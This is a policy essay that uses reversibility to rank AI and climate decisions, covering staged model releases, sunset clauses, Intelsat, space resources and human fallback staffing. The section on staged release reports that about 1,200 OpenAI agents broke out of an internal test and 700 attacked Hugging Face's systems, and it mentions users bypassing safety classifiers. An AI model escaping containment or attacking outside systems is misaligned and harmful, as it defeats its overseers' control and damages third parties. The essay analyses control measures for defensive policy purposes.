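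Gradual harms from AI, such as lost skills and declining political influence, have all the features of losses that appraisals tend to undervalue. They are slow, they have no market price, and competition discourages companies from waiting. But hardly any government has formally appraised these harms, so the argument that policy gives them too little weight relies on an analogy with the loss of forests and oilfields.

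## Using reversibility to set priorities for AI and climate

Officials who cannot put a price on a slow loss of skills can still find out how hard it would be to recover from one. Five questions cover most of what the option-value models and their critics found to matter about a decision:

1. What would it cost to undo, and who would have to undo it?
2. When does the chance to undo it end?
3. What will people learn before then?
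4. What would delay lose for good?
5. Is there a version that would be easier to undo?

A high reversal cost is not enough to justify holding back. A city that digs up its lead water pipes could put them back only at great expense, but it should still go ahead. Nobody is likely to want the pipes back, no research due soon could change that, and each year of delay exposes more children to lead.

It also matters whether the evidence will arrive while the decision can still be undone. Suppose a pesticide will take ten years to reach the groundwater, and a regulator can withdraw it at any time before then. If field studies take three years, the regulator can approve the pesticide and still correct a mistake. If they take fifteen, the regulator has to decide based on what is known now or approve something easier to withdraw.

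One answer can be enough to decide, so officials should not add the five answers into a single score. If an easily reversible version is just as good, for example, they should choose it whatever the other answers are. They should also consider what they know about probability and severity.

### Ranking four decisions

The judgements in this table are illustrative. They assume that all four decisions would do equal harm if they went wrong, and that the AI model is much more capable than any whose weights are already public.

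| | Approving a long-lived coal plant | Passing a climate threshold | Publishing a leading AI model's weights | Giving an AI system lasting authority in a public agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost to undo** | Writing off the plant and removing its carbon from the air | For an ice sheet, a colder climate for tens of thousands of years | Nobody can do it | Low at first, high once skilled staff have left |
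| **When the chance ends** | For the money, when building starts; for the emissions, year by year | Unknown, and perhaps already past for some systems | Soon after publication | After some years, with no clear date |
| **What people will learn** | The future price of clean power | Better estimates, but perhaps no warning | What the model can do, from restricted use | A lot, mostly from trials |
| **What delay loses** | Electricity, if nothing else can supply it | Money spent on replacing equipment early | Some independent research and competition | Better or faster decisions for people waiting now |
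| **Easier version** | Clean power, or a permit with a closing date | A lower and shorter overshoot | Access through the developer's own computers | A fixed term, with staff who can take over |
| **Priority** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The decision to publish the weights comes first because nobody could recall them and the option that is easier to reverse gives up fairly little. But if a rival will publish an equally capable model within three months, too soon for hospitals to prepare, the decision drops to last place and the government should put its effort into the hospitals' defences.

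The coal plant comes last only because the table covers a single plant. Suppose it costs $2 billion to build and emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for forty years. It would warm the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree, so a ministry that ranked plants one at a time would put each of them last. A thousand such plants would add about 0.09°C. Governments pass climate thresholds without deciding to, partly by approving plants, so the general rule for approving them belongs near the top. At $100 a tonne, removing the plant's carbon would cost $500 million for each year it ran, so removing four years of emissions would cost as much as building the plant.

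The ranking of the public agency's decision depends on how fast its caseworkers leave. Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 caseworkers, stops hiring when an AI system takes over, and needs 600 people to decide urgent claims by hand. If 8 per cent leave each year, the agency can no longer take the work back after about six years. A review after five years would be in time, but one at the end of a ten-year contract would be too late. If 20 per cent leave each year, the agency loses the ability to take the work back in the third year, which might be enough to move the decision up to second place.

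The ease of upgrading the system also matters. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models an organisation that can install AI now, run a pilot or wait. Suppose installation costs $12 million and saves $10 million a year with today's models, while next year's models are equally likely to be no better or three times as useful. Over two years, waiting is worth $9 million, because the organisation installs the system only if the models improve. A $2 million pilot that makes staff 20 per cent better at using AI is worth $10 million. Installing now is worth $8 million if the system can never be upgraded and $18 million if it gains the full benefit of better models. Installing now is therefore the best choice only if the system can capture more than a fifth of the improvement.

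In Tewari's model, an organisation's abilities can only grow as it uses AI. Counting the skills that staff lose would make full installation less attractive and strengthen the case for a pilot.

### How the two fields differ

Many climate thresholds are physical, while those for AI are mostly social or technical. Stronger institutions can push back many of AI's thresholds, but nothing similar would help an ice sheet. Jakob Thomä, whose company Theia Finance Labs developed the idea of Silicon Boundaries with the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, says of climate that "the physics does not negotiate". This slightly overstates the contrast, since Brazil can make the Amazon safer by clearing less of it.

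AI and climate differ even more in speed. A power station runs for decades, so a climate rule that takes five years to negotiate still affects most of the station's emissions. AI companies can release a new model within months of first testing it outside the company. Legislators cannot debate each model in that time, so they have to agree beforehand on what would trigger a restriction.

Climate scientists also have far more to measure. They can track temperature, carbon dioxide and ice loss every year, though they cannot say exactly where the thresholds lie. The Oxford group is only beginning to develop indicators for AI's effects on society. The best early signs may be simple, such as how many staff could still do a job without AI.

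Only a few companies can build the most capable AI models, which gives AI regulation a large advantage over climate policy. Almost everyone on Earth causes some emissions, so climate policy has to work through prices, standards and millions of purchases. A government can reach most leading AI developers with a few orders until one of them publishes its model's weights, so rules for AI achieve the most before release.

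### Releasing a model in stages

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a limited group of security teams and operators of critical software. On 9 June it released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Approved security teams got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. The public release came less than three months after the company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

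Each stage works like the mine's pilot project. The developer learns how people try to bypass the safeguards, and defenders have time to fix flaws before everyone else can look for them.

Anthropic could reverse the public release of two new models, and later restore them with a new safeguard, because it had kept the weights private. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that three days after the release, US officials ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from both models, citing a way of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored them worldwide on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass.

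The government had to use export controls because no American law specifies who may stop an AI system or what would justify restarting it. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none specifies who may authorise a return to service. He proposes emergency orders that include the reasons for stopping and the conditions for restarting. The orders would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that they were necessary, so a mistaken order would also be easy to undo.

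Giving people access to a model through the developer's own computers is still not fully reversible. Attackers remember what they learned from the model, and rivals can train their own models on its answers, so Anthropic's classifiers also look for attempts to do this. A model can also cause harm during testing, before any release. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test, and 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents. Officials should therefore count a stage as reversible only if good evidence shows that the developer can contain the model.

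### Agreements that start as temporary

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should end unless legislators reauthorise them, perhaps after twenty years. He adds that the period could instead be a set amount of computation, so that the review would come sooner if AI sped up the pace of change. Thomas Jefferson similarly thought every constitution should expire after 19 years.

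MacAskill's main example is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements that gave the US 60.1 per cent of the votes, though important decisions also needed some support from its allies. The agreements obliged the US government to call a conference to negotiate definitive terms. Negotiations began in 1969, the year the network reached every continent. The new terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent.

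The US and the Europeans both had reasons to accept temporary terms for Intelsat, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The US wanted to move quickly and control early choices, such as the type of satellite. The Europeans expected to be in a stronger position later, once the American lead in technology had shrunk.

With AGI, the leading country's advantage might grow instead, leaving its partners weaker when talks began. MacAskill's draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), calls for definitive terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Five years could be too long if AI were rapidly improving itself. The proposal's practical safeguards are more reassuring because they would give the weaker members something to bargain with. Every founding member's leaders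 could shut down the project's data centres, and nobody could decrypt the model's weights unless two-thirds of the founding members agreed.

Engineers might also be able to build an expiry date into the hardware. Perez describes proposals for processors that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorisation. How well this works would still depend on who decides whether to renew and what evidence they see.

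### Leaving space unclaimed

MacAskill worries that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could claim enough of the solar system's resources to dominate everyone else permanently, without fighting a war. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. He suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement. Countries could ban some uses of space resources, or agree on limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of Earth's. A treaty could also require international agreement for claims beyond the solar system.

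The delay would disrupt little today because hardly anyone is extracting anything in space, and it would give people time to work out a fair division. For the same reason, few governments take the subject seriously. MacAskill thinks they consider rapid expansion very unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years. Enforcement is harder because a country that had pulled far ahead could ignore a treaty it signed when it was weaker. Early rules would at least make any claim that broke them plainly illegitimate, which might matter while other countries could still resist it.

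### A fallback that works without AI

An end date for an AI system's authority is useful only if somebody else can do its work. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) describes a hospital whose oversight committee can order an AI system suspended, although the hospital has no safe way to run the service without it. *AI Debris* (2026) uses "capability debris" to mean the loss of skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence that persists after an organisation removes its AI.

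Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a bank can have an accurate, fair and well-documented AI system and still have no rehearsed way to operate without it. Shelby also warns of silent degradation, in which a system keeps answering on time but its answers get worse. A fallback that starts only when the system goes offline would not respond to this kind of failure. A proper test should therefore include a day when the AI is running but giving wrong answers.

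Staff also need enough practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) calculates the smallest share of cases that people must handle themselves to keep their skills constant:

*h* = γ/(φπ + γ)

Here γ is the rate at which skill fades, φ is the rate at which people learn, and π is how often the AI fails. If φ is ten times γ, people have to handle half of all cases when the AI fails one time in ten, and 91 per cent when it fails one time in a hundred. A more reliable AI gives people fewer mistakes to learn from, so they need more practice, which cancels most of the savings.

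Park and colleagues recommend much less practice, with staff working without AI about one day in five. The models differ partly because the formula links learning to the AI's failures. An agency could weaken that link by giving staff simulated cases, as airlines do with pilots. Neither model has strong evidence behind it, so the agency should regularly test whether its staff can take over and use the results to set the amount of practice.

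### Lobbying, permanent protections and rivals

Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that temporary laws make planning difficult and give interest groups a reason to lobby at every renewal. The number of American tax provisions due to expire rose from fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s to more than a hundred a decade later, and Congress renewed some of the most important ones at the end of 2010. Kysar recommends a presumption against temporary laws, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. Giving an AI system authority over benefit claims is an experiment, so an end date is easier to defend there than in the tax code, though the company that sells the system would still lobby hard to keep it.

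Renewal can also become a formality. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* says sunset laws work best when legislators have to vote for renewal and might refuse. It reports that output per person in American states was about 27 per cent higher within ten years of adopting these laws. An effect that large is hard to believe, and the estimate shrinks considerably when researchers exclude poorly matched states. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that a formal channel for objections can make officials bolder by making it look legitimate to hand more work to AI.

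Some protections, such as the right to appeal to a human judge, should stay in force until someone repeals them, because people would lose them if they lapsed. Legislators can put end dates on the powers they give to AI systems, since an agency goes back to human decisions when those powers expire. Emergency stop orders are an exception among protections and should expire, because officials could abuse an order that never ended.

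The objection that is hardest to answer is that a cautious country or company may be overtaken. If the US slowed its AI development, China might not, and MacAskill notes that whoever secretly broke an agreement would benefit from rapid progress. He is somewhat hopeful because leaders in both countries would probably find an economy that doubled every six months destabilising, and their spies would probably notice cheating. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for coordinated checks as AI becomes more capable. Endorsing a proposal is easy, so it is weak evidence that they would slow down when it mattered.

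Acting alone usually achieves more in climate policy than in AI. A country that cuts its emissions reduces warming even if others do nothing, although some of its industry may move abroad. An AI company that withholds a dangerous model delays the danger only until a rival catches up, and any longer delay requires an agreement.

### Irreversibility as the organising idea of AI safety

In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) propose making irreversibility the central concern of AI safety. They argue that nobody can prove an advanced AI system will always be right, so institutions should ensure no single system can release irreversible power. Under their proposal, AI systems would have no final authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, and no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or large computer clusters. Nor could they expand their own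 permissions or abilities without outside approval.

Much of this is sensible. An auditor can check what a system is allowed to do without predicting what it will do. The limits also address very small risks that are repeated very often. If a system takes a million actions a day, and each has a one in ten million chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of such a loss is about 10 per cent every day.

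Shu and Wei also offer a theorem that people stay in control as long as all three limits hold. In their proof, they argue that the limits cap an AI system's power, but they do not show that this cap is below the power of the strongest human institution, which the theorem requires. They acknowledge that researchers still have to calibrate the model for particular sectors.

The limits would sometimes be too strict. An AI system that protects a power grid may have to disconnect part of it in a fraction of a second, and waiting for a person could cause the permanent damage that the limits are meant to prevent. The limits could also be too loose. The benefits agency could have people make every important decision while its AI handled routine claims, and still lose the staff it would need to take the work back. Shu and Wei describe this kind of drift, but their theorem assumes that the limits never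 weaken.

A more modest approach treats irreversibility as one of several properties of a harm. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) ranks eleven categories of harm by how irreversible they are. Such a ranking is too coarse to guide a particular decision, because one category can include both a stolen payment that a bank refunds the next day and the loss of a family's home.

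Irreversibility is more useful for deciding which powers to withhold from AI systems than for defining AI safety. Most people harmed by AI this year will probably suffer something reversible, such as a fraud or a wrongly refused benefit, and a field focused on permanent losses could easily neglect them.
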